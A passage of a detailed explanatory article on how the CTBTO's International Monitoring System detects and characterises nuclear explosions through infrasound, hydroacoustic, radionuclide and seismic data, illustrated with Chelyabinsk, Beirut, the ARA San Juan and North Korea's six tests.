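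The warmth of the stratosphere is usually not quite enough by itself to open the waveguide. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at 15 °C, but at about 330 near the top of the stratosphere, where it is perhaps −3 °C. A wind of 10 metres per second in the direction of travel makes up the difference, while a wind in the opposite direction removes the waveguide. Researchers add the wind speed in the direction of travel to the speed of sound at 50 km and divide by the speed of sound at the ground. A ratio of 1 or more means the waveguide is open.

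At middle latitudes, the stratospheric wind blows from the east in summer and from the west in winter. Stations west of an explosion therefore detect it better in summer, and stations east of it in winter. Ceranna and co-authors, who processed almost a decade of IMS recordings, found that this reversal largely determines where signals are expected. There is also a gap out to about 200 km from the source, where the sound has gone up and not yet come down. Some sound returns from above 100 km, but the thin air there absorbs much of it.

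### From the period of a wave to the energy of an explosion

A larger explosion pushes aside a larger volume of air, and the pressure wave takes longer to pass. The size of the disturbed region grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the energy should grow roughly with the cube of the wave's period. Silber, Trigo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-parameter constraints on empirical infrasound period-yield relations for bolides*, tested this on bolides, very bright meteors that release much of their energy as they break up. They had 362 infrasound detections of 138 bolides, whose energies US government satellites had measured independently from the flash. Their relation for a single station is:

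log₁₀ E = (3.30 ± 0.14) log₁₀ P − (1.89 ± 0.10)

Here E is the energy in kilotons and P the period in seconds. *Cross-Validation of Infrasound Detections and Fireball Observations from the Global Fireball Observatory* (2026) already uses it to estimate the energies of fireballs. An older relation, which the US Air Force derived from nuclear tests, has almost the same slope but a lower constant:

log₁₀ E = 3.34 log₁₀ P − 2.28

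For a period of 5 seconds, the first relation gives 2.6 kilotons and the second gives 1.1. The ± figures give the uncertainty of the fitted line, but an estimate for a single event can be much further off. A 10 per cent error in the period alone changes the estimated energy by about 37 per cent. Silber and colleagues show that, for some periods, using a different published relation can change the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

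Analysts can also use the wave's amplitude, but it depends heavily on distance and on the winds along the path, so they would need to know the state of the atmosphere at the time. Most researchers prefer to use the period because it changes less as the wave travels.

### The Chelyabinsk meteor

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 19 metres across broke up over Chelyabinsk in Russia, producing the largest infrasound signal the IMS had ever recorded. Twenty of the 42 infrasound stations then operating detected it, and the farthest was 15,000 km away in Antarctica, according to CTBTO (2013). Le Pichon, Ceranna and colleagues (2013), in *The 2013 Russian fireball largest ever detected by CTBTO infrasound sensors*, identified waves that had circled the globe twice, travelling up to about 85,000 km over almost three days.

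Several other instruments recorded the same event, so the infrasound estimates could be checked against them. Brown, Assink and colleagues, in *The Chelyabinsk airburst*, averaged the wave periods from a dozen infrasound stations and obtained 600 kilotons, with a range of 350 to 990. An earlier, preliminary estimate by Le Pichon and colleagues, also from infrasound periods, was 460. Seismic waves gave 430 kilotons (220 to 630), the flash measured by US government sensors gave 530 (450 to 640), and video recordings gave at least 470. Brown and colleagues settled on 400 to 600 kilotons. The infrasound results agree with the rest, but even with a dozen good stations, the top of the infrasound range is almost three times the bottom.

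Twenty-two stations missed the 2013 Russian meteor, which exploded with a force of about 500 kilotons. *CTBT infrasound network performance to detect the 2013 Russian fireball event* traces the misses mainly to the direction of the waves and to background noise. The meteor released its energy along a line and sent the strongest waves out sideways, so stations at right angles to its path did best. Stations where it was night also had an advantage, because there was less noise. The stratospheric waveguide had little influence on waves this long. A nuclear bomb explodes at a point, so its waves would have no such preferred direction, but background noise would still make a test harder to detect, especially one of only one kiloton.

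### The Beirut explosion

The Beirut explosion is a better guide to that smaller scale. On 4 August 2020, about 2,750 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at the city's port. Five IMS infrasound stations, 2,454 to 6,240 km away, detected the blast. They were in Tunisia, Germany, Ivory Coast, the Azores and Cape Verde, all west of Beirut, as expected in August. *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion* (Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) used these five stations to locate the source, with an error of 56 km. The error fell to 44 km when only the three stations with the clearest signals were used.

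They then compared yield estimates from several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Yield in kilotons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Infrasound, from the period | 0.86–1.47, average 1.06 |
| Infrasound, from the amplitude and typical winds | 0.22–1.35, average 0.86 |
| Seismic body-wave magnitude | 0.13–0.34 |
| Building damage in satellite radar images | 0.4–2 |
| Videos, in earlier studies | 0.3–1.12 |
| Quantity of ammonium nitrate | about 1.4 |

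The last figure assumes that ammonium nitrate has half the explosive power of TNT and that all of it exploded. If that figure is about right, the yield estimated from the period was reasonable, and the one estimated from the seismic magnitude was too low by a factor of at least four. Pilger and colleagues expected the seismic estimate to be low because the magnitude formulas apply to buried explosions and this one was at the surface. The IDC measured an mb of 3.2, which corresponds to only 130 tons under the Nevada relation.

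Pilger and colleagues also obtained 1.08 kilotons from the seismic waveforms, but their calculation starts from the pressure that a 1.1-kiloton explosion would produce, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. More detailed wind data did not improve the amplitude method's estimate. The average dropped to 0.54 kilotons because the formula had been fitted with typical winds.

The blast put some energy directly into the harbour, and seismometers on the seabed south of Cyprus recorded the underwater sound clearly. Pilger and colleagues did not derive a yield from it, so the Beirut explosion does not show how well hydroacoustic data can measure a blast. *Trilateration of blast wave arrival time* (Karlsen, Farrimond and colleagues, 2025) calculates an explosion's yield and position from when the blast wave reaches different places. The method estimated the charge to within 6.3 per cent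 in small laboratory explosions, and the paper also applies it to social media footage from Beirut. Using footage requires nearby cameras, which a monitoring agency could not count on at a remote test site.

### The deep sound channel

Sound travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure. Below a warm ocean surface, the water gets colder with depth, so sound slows down. Deeper still, the temperature hardly changes but the pressure keeps rising, so sound speeds up again. Sound is slowest at the axis of the SOFAR (Sound Fixing and Ranging) channel, about a kilometre down in much of the ocean. Sound that moves above or below the axis bends back towards it, so much of it never reaches the surface or the seabed, where it would lose energy.

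The channel also helps sound carry farther. Sound trapped in it spreads over a growing ring, so its intensity falls inversely with distance, rather than with the square of the distance as it does when sound spreads over a growing sphere in open water. Seawater absorbs very little sound at low frequencies. *Interpretation of detections of volcanic activity at Ioto Island* recounts that in the 1950s, hydrophones in the channel picked up a Japanese volcano about 8,000 km away. With ranges like these, eleven well-placed stations can cover the oceans.

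Coverage is uneven, though. Islands and undersea ridges block or scatter the sound, and a shallow source sends less of it into the channel. In a model of one 6,050 km path in the South Atlantic, raising the source from a depth of 300 metres to 50 metres weakened the signal by about 15 decibels, to less than a fifth of its original amplitude.

Six of the eleven stations use hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on levels of deep-ocean acoustic noise* describes the usual layout as two groups of three, one on either side of an island, with the hydrophones in each group about 2 km apart. With only one group, the island would block sound from one side. The three hydrophones in a group together show the direction a sound came from. The Cape Leeuwin station in Australia has only one group.

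The other five are T-stations, which use seismometers on small islands or near the coast. When sound from the ocean hits the underwater slope of an island, part of it continues through the rock as a seismic wave. These stations are cheaper and much easier to repair than hydrophones on the seabed, but the conversion weakens the higher frequencies and blurs the signal. That makes it harder to tell an explosion from an undersea earthquake.

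### The bubble pulse

An underwater explosion creates a bubble of hot gas. The bubble expands too far, the surrounding water crushes it, and it rebounds with a second pulse. The process may repeat several times as the bubble rises. If the explosion is so shallow that the bubble breaks the surface, there is no second pulse. Otherwise, the delay T between the first two pulses follows an empirical formula:

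T ≈ 2.11 W^(1/3) / (d + 10.1)^(5/6)

T is in seconds, W is the charge in kilograms of TNT and d is the depth in metres. The delay increases with the charge and decreases with depth, so an analyst who knows only the delay cannot work out both the charge and the depth.

After thousands of kilometres, the two pulses may overlap. The analyst can still find the delay between them, because adding a signal to a delayed copy of itself strengthens some frequencies and cancels others at regular intervals, a pattern seismologists call scalloping. *Natural and Anthropogenic Sources of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasonic Waves* cites two events in the Bay of Bengal that researchers identified as explosions from their scalloping and strong high frequencies.

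### The search for the ARA San Juan

The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic on 15 November 2017. CTBTO reported that two hydrophone stations, at Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands, had recorded a short underwater event at 13:51 GMT, about three hours after the submarine's last contact. The stations are roughly 6,000 and 7,700 km from where the event occurred.

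The IDC's automatic software had not listed the event, because its settings reject signals that do not resemble nuclear explosions. Five days later, analysts began a special search for signals from the submarine's route. The two directions the signals came from crossed near the submarine's last known position. At 6,000 km, however, a one-degree error in direction shifts the location by about 90 km, and the 90 per cent confidence ellipse covered 33,659 square kilometres. A seismic station in Argentina, outside the IMS, had also recorded a weak P wave, and adding this data reduced the ellipse to 748 square kilometres.

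On 1 December, the Argentine Navy tested the result by dropping a depth charge equivalent to 102 kg of TNT from an aircraft, north-east of the submarine's last known position. Both hydrophone stations recorded the explosion, and analysts placed it 39 km from the announced drop point. The delay between the explosion's pulses was about 0.45 seconds at both stations, for which the formula gives a depth of about 30 metres. A year later, searchers found the wreck at a depth of about 900 metres, less than 20 km from the position the CTBTO had calculated.

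The cause of the sound is less certain than its location. The sound also had an echo about a third of a second later, but the delay was slightly shorter at Crozet than at Ascension. A bubble pulse should have the same delay everywhere, so the difference is evidence against an explosion in the water. *Underwater acoustic analysis reveals unique pressure signals associated with aircraft crashes* nevertheless attributes the signal to explosions in the submarine. A hull collapsing under water pressure would also make a sharp sound. Acoustics Today's *Utilizing CTBT Hydroacoustic Stations* (2019) explains that the sound reached Ascension through the deep channel but passed through polar waters on the way to Crozet, which spread it out in time. This makes the two recordings harder to compare.

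### Combining ground, water and air

Waves from one explosion travel at about 6 km per second in rock, 1.5 in water and 0.3 in air. At 300 km, they arrive after roughly 50 seconds, 200 seconds and 17 minutes. A site that records two of them can estimate its distance from the source from the gap between their arrival times, much as people do with lightning and thunder. One type of sensor can record both. After the Beirut explosion, the airborne sound shook the ground on Cyprus enough for eight seismometers to record it, and Pilger and colleagues used those arrivals to place the source within 5 km of the port.

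Analysts can also infer something about an explosion's depth by comparing the strength of its seismic and infrasound waves. A blast in an open-pit mine throws rock upward and pushes directly on the air, so it may produce infrasound even when its seismic signal is weak. A deeply buried nuclear test produces a strong seismic signal but little infrasound. By CTBTO's count, 94 seismic stations detected North Korea's test in February 2013, but only two infrasound stations did. If a suspicious seismic event comes with clear infrasound from the same place and time, a surface blast becomes more likely. A lack of infrasound is weaker evidence against one, because unfavorable wind or noise at the station may have prevented detection.

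Neither the air nor the sea stations can show that an explosion was nuclear. The Chelyabinsk meteor released more than thirty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb without any nuclear reaction. Formulas from nuclear tests still gave a fair estimate of its size, because the long waves that reach distant stations depend mostly on the energy released. At sea, the bubble pulse distinguishes explosions from earthquakes, but chemical explosions produce it too. Researchers found more than 300 explosions in six years of hydrophone data, from sources such as naval exercises, construction and fishing with explosives.

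## How can radioactive particles and gas show that an explosion was nuclear?

Fission produces radioactive fragments that hardly occur in nature. The IMS's radionuclide stations search the air for these fragments and are the only part of the system that collects evidence specific to a nuclear reaction. Satellites can detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the open air, but they belong to individual states, not the IMS.

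Physicists have also considered detecting antineutrinos, particles that fission fragments emit. A state could not contain them underground because they pass through rock almost unimpeded, but nearly all of them would pass through a detector for the same reason. *Antineutrino Detectors Remain Impractical for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2020) estimates what such detectors would cost, both for worldwide monitoring and for a test site whose owner cooperates, and concludes that they are still impractical.

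### Particles from the air, gas from underground

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere vaporises the bomb. As the fireball cools, the vapour condenses into fine radioactive particles, which the wind can carry around the world unless rain washes them out. A particle station blows air through a filter for 24 hours, leaves the filter for up to another day while natural short-lived radioactivity fades, and then records the gamma rays that the filter gives off. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which analysts use to identify it. IDC analysts look for 84 isotopes. Some are fission fragments, and others form when neutrons from an explosion make ordinary materials radioactive. Analysts can use pairs such as barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140 to date the explosion.

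When the explosion is underground, most of these elements never escape. The heat melts the surrounding rock, which collects at the bottom of the cavity and traps much of the radioactive material as it solidifies. Xenon is a noble gas, so its atoms rarely form chemical bonds and can stay in the gas above the molten rock. *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* describes two ways this gas can reach the surface. The pressure of the explosion can force it through cracks soon afterwards, or a weather-related drop in surface air pressure can draw it out later. Once in the air, xenon neither settles on the ground nor reacts with anything, which *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* describes as an advantage for both measuring and modelling it.

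### Four isotopes of xenon

The IMS measures four radioactive isotopes of xenon. They differ widely in half-life, the time it takes half the atoms to decay. The last two columns show how much of each isotope remains if no new xenon forms.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 5 days | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 75% | 44% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 51% | 15% |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 21% | 1% |
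| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.01% | practically none |

The "m" stands for metastable, which means the nucleus holds extra energy and releases it later. All of these isotopes except xenon-135 last long enough to travel thousands of kilometres in useful amounts, but they all decay too quickly to build up in the atmosphere from year to year.

Most of this xenon forms as radioactive iodine decays, rather than directly from fission. This takes hours for xenon-135 and several weeks for xenon-131m. If the iodine and xenon stay together in the cavity, the amount of xenon-133 peaks about three days after the explosion. A one-kiloton fission explosion produces roughly 10¹⁶ becquerels (decays per second) of xenon-133.

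Argon-37, another noble gas, outlasts all four, with a half-life of 35 days. It forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. According to *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (2010), its signal should be stronger than xenon's from about 50 days after an explosion, and gas from a well near the cavity left by Gasbuggy, a 27-kiloton US underground test, confirmed this. But argon-37 gives off very weak radiation and is hard to measure, so it is mainly useful to inspectors who can take samples at the site.

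### From air to a measurement

Ordinary, non-radioactive xenon makes up about one part in eleven million of the air. Radioactive xenon behaves the same way chemically, so a station collects as much xenon as it can. A pump draws in air, and the system removes water and carbon dioxide, which would otherwise fill the xenon traps. The air then flows through these traps, where activated charcoal holds xenon more strongly than it holds nitrogen or oxygen. Heating the charcoal releases the xenon along with some radon, a natural radioactive gas that would swamp the measurement. The two gases then pass through a column at different speeds, which separates them. The system measures the volume of purified xenon to determine how much air the sample came from.

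*SAUNA III* (Aldener, Axelsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a new Swedish system that processes 40 cubic metres of air at a time. That much air contains about 3.5 millilitres of xenon. Karlsson's *Lessons learned SAUNA III*, a poster from the manufacturer, gives a recovery target of 3 millilitres.

In the SAUNA systems, the purified xenon goes into a small cell that detects electrons, inside a larger crystal that detects gamma rays and X-rays. A decaying xenon atom often gives off an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same moment. The software selects these pairs, a method called beta-gamma coincidence counting. This excludes most stray radiation, which usually sets off only one of the two detectors. Layers of lead, tin and copper also reduce the stray radiation that reaches the crystal.

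The energies of the pair identify the isotope. Xenon-133 emits a gamma ray of 81 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and xenon-135 one of 250 keV. The two metastable isotopes both produce X-rays of about 30 keV, so analysts have to tell them apart by the energy of their electrons, which is 129 keV for xenon-131m and 199 keV for xenon-133m. According to Scienta Sensor Systems' *SAUNA II*, a brochure for the previous model, that system is highly sensitive to these two isotopes because it records electron energies.

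A few counts above background may be chance, so a system's sensitivity is given as its minimum detectable concentration, the lowest concentration it will detect with a stated probability, usually 95 per cent. For xenon-133, the IMS requires 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre or better. Karlsson's poster on SAUNA III lists 0.2 for xenon-133, 0.15 for each of the metastable isotopes and 0.35 for xenon-135. The poster gives no unit, but millibecquerels per cubic metre is the usual one and fits the numbers. At 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, the xenon-133 in 40 cubic metres of air undergoes about one decay every two minutes.

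### Shorter samples and new equipment

Among the older systems, the French SPALAX takes 24 hours to collect a sample, and the Swedish SAUNA and Russian ARIX take 12, according to *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*. The newer SAUNA III takes six. Shorter sampling helps most when a plume, the cloud of released gas, passes quickly. If the plume stays over the station for six hours, a 24-hour sample mixes it with 18 hours of clean air, and the measured concentration falls to a quarter of the plume's actual level.

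Xenon-135 also decays while the station is still collecting. If its concentration in the air is constant, the fraction left at the end of a collection time T is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λT, where λ = ln 2 / half-life

Liu, Kalinowski and colleagues, in *Characterization of CTBT-Relevant Radioxenon Detections at IMS Stations*, use this factor to convert between the activity in a sample and the concentration in the air. For xenon-135, the factor is 46 per cent over 24 hours and 80 per cent over six.

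SAUNA III is one of four new designs, along with SPALAX-NG from France, MIKS from Russia and Xenon International from the United States. The CTBTO tests each design for a year before accepting it. SPALAX-NG passed in 2021, according to Couchaux's *Perspective for SPALAX-NG improvement* (2025). Teledyne Brown Engineering, which manufactures Xenon International, reports in *Xenon International* that the system achieved 97 per cent data availability, well above the 2024 average for the network's noble gas systems. Commercial production started late, and the first commercial unit began trial operation in Virginia in May 2024, according to *Initial Operational and Processing Experience for Data from the First Commercial Unit* (Davies, Gohla and colleagues, 2025).

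By September 2025, Karlsson counted five SAUNA III systems in the IMS. The early ones had worn pumps, corroded drains, and software that crashed and lost data when the internet connection failed. Coverage has grown much more slowly than sensitivity. The CTBTO had 25 certified noble gas systems at the end of 2018 and 26 at the end of 2025.

### Xenon from medicine and power

As monitoring stations become more sensitive, they detect more xenon unrelated to weapons. Most of it comes from plants that make molybdenum-99, which decays into an isotope hospitals use in medical scans. Producers irradiate uranium in a reactor, usually for several days, and then dissolve it quickly because molybdenum-99 has a half-life of less than three days. Dissolving the uranium releases xenon, and the plant's filters trap only part of it. Power reactors produce much more xenon but keep nearly all of it inside sealed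 fuel rods. Hospitals also release a little because doctors give some patients xenon-133.

*A Review of Global Radioxenon Background Research and Issues* puts the quantities side by side:

| Source | Xenon released, in becquerels |
|---|---|
| Power reactor | about 10⁹ a day on average |
| Medical-isotope plant | 10⁹ to 10¹³ a day |
| Underground nuclear explosion | from less than 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ in total |

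An underground test that leaks little may therefore release less xenon than an isotope plant does on a normal day. Individual sources also vary widely. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes* gives a range of 10⁷ to 10¹¹ becquerels a day for one reactor unit, and mentions pulses from isotope plants of up to 10¹⁵ becquerels in a few hours. Together, the major isotope plants release about ten times as much xenon as all the world's power reactors, according to Auer (2021).

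*Emissions from Nuclear Power Plants and Medical Isotope Production Facilities* (2023) reports that the stations detect radioactive xenon from civil facilities every day. Analysts could mistake this xenon for a sign of a test or, probably more often, miss a weak signal from a test hidden by it. The IDC sorts samples partly by what is normal for each station. Level A means no radioxenon, level B means a typical concentration, and level C means an unusual one. Even unusual amounts mostly come from civil facilities, according to Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, so a level C sample calls for further investigation but is not yet evidence of an explosion.

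### Separating the sources by isotope ratios

A bomb makes all its fission products at once, whereas a power reactor makes them over months or years. In a reactor, the short-lived isotopes soon decay as fast as they form, while xenon-131m keeps accumulating for weeks. Neutrons in the reactor also destroy much of its xenon-135. Fresh gas from a bomb therefore contains relatively more of the short-lived isotopes. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 may be 10,000 times as high after an underground explosion as in a release from a reactor.

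The standard way to compare xenon isotopes goes back to *Discrimination of nuclear explosions against civilian sources*. Analysts plot the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m on the horizontal axis and the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A steep line divides the plot, with reactors on the left and explosions on the right. As gas from an explosion ages, both ratios fall and its point moves down and to the left, but the calculated path stays to the right of the line, so analysts can use the plot without knowing when the explosion happened. Dilution doesn't change the ratios, because it reduces all four isotopes by the same factor.

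The plot is hard to use mainly because it requires all four isotopes. Xenon-135 is practically gone after five days, and one or more of the others is often too weak to measure. Xenon-133 and xenon-131m alone are not always enough to show that the gas came from a test, because gas that leaked weeks after a test can have the same ratio of the two as gas from an isotope plant.

When air contains xenon from more than one source, analysts can mistake a reactor release for an explosion, or the reverse. Extra xenon-133 moves a point down, which can put gas from a reactor on the explosion side of the sloping line. Extra xenon-131m moves a point to the left, which can make gas from an explosion look civil. The calculated path for explosions also assumes that the gases stay well mixed in a sealed cavity, but Liu and colleagues point out that iodine sinks into the melt and gas leaks out, and both change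 the ratios.

In *Tuning alarm levels for Xenon isotope detection*, Kimstrand tried a set of alarm rules on measurements from four Nordic stations. The rules reserve the highest alarm for samples whose isotope ratios point to an explosion. They produced 196 low alarms, one medium alarm and no high ones. This suggests that using isotope ratios can prevent many false alarms, but the trial provides little evidence about how many real nuclear tests the rules would miss.

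### Measuring emissions at the chimney

In 2013, the CTBTO announced that producers of medical isotopes had joined an effort to reduce their emissions. The simplest way is to hold the gas while it decays, since less than 2 per cent of the xenon-133 is left after 30 days. As a rule of thumb, a plant that releases no more than 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day has no appreciable effect on the IMS. The largest emitters release about 2,000 times as much. The plant at Chalk River in Canada, then the world's largest source of these emissions, closed in 2018, but world production of the medical isotope molybdenum-99 was growing by about 1.5 per cent a year at the time.

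A plant that cannot stop its emissions can at least report them. STAX, a project led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, installs monitors in the chimneys of nuclear facilities. Participants include ANSTO in Australia and IRE in Belgium, and their data go to a central database in confidence (World Nuclear News, *Isotope producers in atmospheric monitoring initiative*). *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)* (2023) describes monitors at two isotope plants. By September 2025 the project was in its seventh year and sharing data with national data centres (Metz, Doll and colleagues, *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)*, 2025).

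In a 2015 exercise, modellers who knew what a plant had released could calculate its contribution at an IMS station to within 10 to 15 per cent. That is much better than guessing, but the error is still sizeable near a large plant. If the plant contributes 5 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, a 10 per cent error is 0.5 millibecquerels per cubic metre, more than twice the lowest concentration that SAUNA III can detect.

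The chimney data have also overturned a prediction that xenon from isotope plants would look much like a bomb's. Simulations had predicted this because the plants irradiate uranium only briefly and process it quickly. Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, found that measurements from two plants always fell on the civil side of the line. They simulated five possible reasons and concluded that only mixing could explain the full spread of the data. Before release, the fresh gas mixes with gas left over from earlier batches, which is rich in xenon-131m.

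This makes the ratio plot more useful than researchers had thought. But two plants are a small sample, and in the abstract of the same talk, Friese, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) limit the finding to releases that contain xenon-131m. Even when a plant releases that isotope, a distant station may receive too little to measure. By 2025, there had been clearer progress in measuring and understanding emissions than in reducing them.

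### Following the wind backwards

The CTBTO uses atmospheric transport modelling to find out where a sample's xenon came from. Its program, FLEXPART, tracks large numbers of imaginary particles through wind fields based on weather data. Analysts run it backwards in time, so the particles start at the station during the hours when it was collecting air and drift upwind. A release could have reached the station from places where many of the particles pass near the ground.

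FLEXPART divides the map into cells of half a degree and time into steps of three hours. For each cell and step it gives a dilution factor M, which links the amount released there, S, to the concentration at the station, C:

C = S × M

Suppose a station measures 1 millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre. If M for one cell is 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre, a release there would have been 10¹² becquerels, which could have come from an isotope plant or a leaking test. If M for another cell is 10⁻²⁰, a release there would have been 10¹⁷ becquerels, about ten times all the xenon-133 from a one-kiloton explosion, which rules out a small test in that cell. Many combinations of cell and time usually remain possible, because a small release nearby and a larger, earlier one farther upwind can produce the same reading.

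More samples narrow down where the release could have happened. For each cell, analysts calculate how well a release there would match all the measurements, and the cells that match best form the possible source region. Samples without xenon also help, because they make a release less likely in places whose air reached the station. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* used 57 observations from four stations, some with xenon and some without.

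Running the model backwards narrows the source only to a region and a span of time, because a sample averages the air over many hours, turbulence spreads the plume, and errors in the wind data add up with every day of travel. Even a single cell of the model's grid covers about 3,000 square kilometres at the equator, three times the area that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. If seismic stations have already located an explosion, analysts can run the model forwards from that place and check whether gas released there would have arrived at the right time. Modellers have not settled whether forward and backward runs are equivalent. The CTBTO listed this question among the topics for a workshop in November 2026, along with how to explain the uncertainty to policy makers.

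### Uranium or plutonium?

Governments would also like to know what a bomb was made of. Particles can help because they may contain uranium or plutonium that did not undergo fission. Xenon seldom helps because fission of either metal produces the same four xenon isotopes in similar proportions, and the differences are easy to confuse with the effects of the gas's age and its leakage from the cavity.

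Liu and colleagues give the example of a sample collected in Japan in April 2013, which researchers link to North Korea's test that February. They used the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m to calculate how long before the end of sampling the explosion took place. The result was 47.3 ± 2.5 days if the bomb used uranium-235, and 45.5 ± 2.4 days if it used plutonium-239. The real interval was 54.5 days. At that age the ratio halves every eight or nine days, so the gap between the two results corresponds to a difference of only about 15 per cent in the ratio, less than the roughly 20 per cent uncertainty in the measurement. Even with the date known from seismic data, analysts could not use this ratio to tell which metal the bomb used, because the error from the simplified model of the cavity was several times larger than the difference between the two results.

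## What did the network record of North Korea's six tests?

Every declared nuclear test since 1998 took place at Punggye-ri, a site in north-eastern North Korea where several tunnel systems lead into the mountains. *North Korea's Next Nuclear Test* (2022), from 38 North, a website that follows the country's weapons programmes, says North Korea used the east portal for the first test and the north portal for the other five. Those five explosions were all under Mount Mantap.

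The magnitudes in the table are the IDC's, as listed by Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021) in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*. The station counts and times come from the CTBTO. The ranges of published yields come from *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, by Voytan, Lay and colleagues, which collected them from dozens of earlier papers. The last column applies the formula that paper derived for the site, mb = 4.13 + 0.9 log₁₀ Y, for use with magnitudes from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

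| Test | IDC magnitude (mb) | IMS stations | First automatic results | Published yields (kilotons) | Yield from the site formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | under 2 hours | 0.5–2 | 1.5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 90 minutes | 1–10.5 | 4.3 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | just over 1 hour | 7.5–32.5 | 12 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 77 | about 1 hour | 2–24.4 | 12 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | over 100 | soon after detection | 3–115 | 20 |
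| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | about 1 hour | 30–300 | 260 |

A single outlier can set either end of a published range, so most estimates may lie much closer together. One later estimate for the 2017 test, about 400 kilotons, is above the range.

### Why these tests were easy to detect

Mount Mantap consists mainly of granite or diorite, hard rocks that transmit a blast's energy well. The area also has few natural earthquakes. Before September 2016, the IDC had found no seismic events around the site except the tests. Because North Korea kept using the same site, analysts could compare each new signal with the earlier ones. Within a day of the January 2016 test, the CTBTO noted that its waveforms resembled those of the 2013 test.

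North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test, six days before the first explosion, so governments were already paying attention. In 2009 and 2013, the first automatic results reached governments before North Korea announced the test. The network did not need an announcement to detect an explosion, but publicity affected how much work analysts put into it. As Pearce recounts in *North Korea*, the 2006 explosion was one of more than 100 events in that day's reviewed bulletin, and one of ten that the IDC's screening could not dismiss as natural. Analysts finished the bulletin in two days because of member states' interest. The CTBTO acknowledged that this took resources from other work, and that the quick result was valid only as an exception.

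Even the small 2006 explosion showed the expected contrast between P and S waves. The array at Wonju, South Korea, recorded a sharper P wave and weaker S waves from the explosion than from a 2002 earthquake of mb 3.9 that occurred less than 80 km from the test site.

Between the first test and the third, in 2013, the number of IMS seismic stations grew from 89 to 160, while the number of IMS stations that detected the test more than quadrupled. Much of the increase in detections must therefore be due to the larger explosions. The January 2016 test supports this, since it was slightly weaker than the 2013 test and fewer seismic stations contributed (77, compared with 94).

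New stations also made the locations more accurate, especially the array at Ussuriysk in Russia, which started operating about 410 km from the site in December 2008. The IDC's error ellipse shrank from 880 square kilometres in 2006 to 265 in 2009 and 109 in 2017. All three areas are small enough for an on-site inspection, although the first automatic ellipse in 2006 was too large, at 2,389 square kilometres.

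### Measuring the distance between tests

Even in 2017, with 131 seismic stations, the IDC's error ellipse was about 12 km across. In *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (2019) added 25 stations from other networks and found that this hardly helped, because the nearest was still 372 km away. As at Lop Nor, seismologists can measure the distance between two events far more accurately than the position of either.

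To locate one test relative to another, an analyst uses cross-correlation to find the time shift at which one station's recordings of the two tests match best. The P waves that first reach stations in the region travel at about 8 km per second, so if the second explosion was 100 metres closer to the station, its wave took about an eightieth of a second less to arrive. One station shows only how much nearer or farther the second explosion was, so the analyst needs stations in several directions.

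Gaebler and colleagues measured these differences to within about 0.025 seconds at 19 stations. They located the last five tests within a radius of 400 metres and the 2006 test about 2 km to the east, with an estimated error of less than 100 metres in each relative position. The recordings from 2006 and 2017 matched the others somewhat less well, probably because these were the smallest and largest explosions and pushed on the rock for different lengths of time.

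This gives the tests' positions relative to each other but not their absolute locations. To estimate those, Gaebler and colleagues used radar images from January 2016 and assumed that the explosion was directly below the point where the ground had moved most. Their position for the 2017 test is about 4 km from the IDC's. According to the coordinates Voytan and colleagues used, the tests of September 2016 and September 2017 were about 200 metres apart.

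### How burial depth changes the yield estimate

Once a test's position is known, the terrain limits its possible depth. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017) estimates that up to 800 metres of rock lie above the tunnels from the north portal. The tunnels probably slope upward so that water drains out. Voytan and colleagues assume a slope of 4 per cent, which reduces the depth by up to about 80 metres.

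Deeper rock is under more pressure and resists the explosion more, so a large bomb at great depth can shake the ground no more than a smaller one nearer the surface. Depth also determines how long after the direct P wave the echo from the surface arrives. For an explosion 700 metres down, the delay is only about a quarter of a second, so the two waves overlap at distant stations, and the echo can raise or lower the peak that analysts use for the magnitude.

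Comparing two tests can help separate depth from yield. Taking the ratio of two recordings from the same station largely cancels the effects of the path, leaving the differences between the explosions. Arms Control Wonk's *DPRK Nuclear Tests* (2011), a blog post, describes how Jack Murphy and colleagues used such ratios for the first two tests. They obtained 0.9 kilotons at a depth of 200 metres for 2006 and 4.6 kilotons at 550 metres for 2009, a yield ratio of about five. The IDC's magnitudes alone would give a yield ratio of less than four, using the slope of the Semipalatinsk formula. The greater depth of the second test can explain the difference.

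### The test of September 2017

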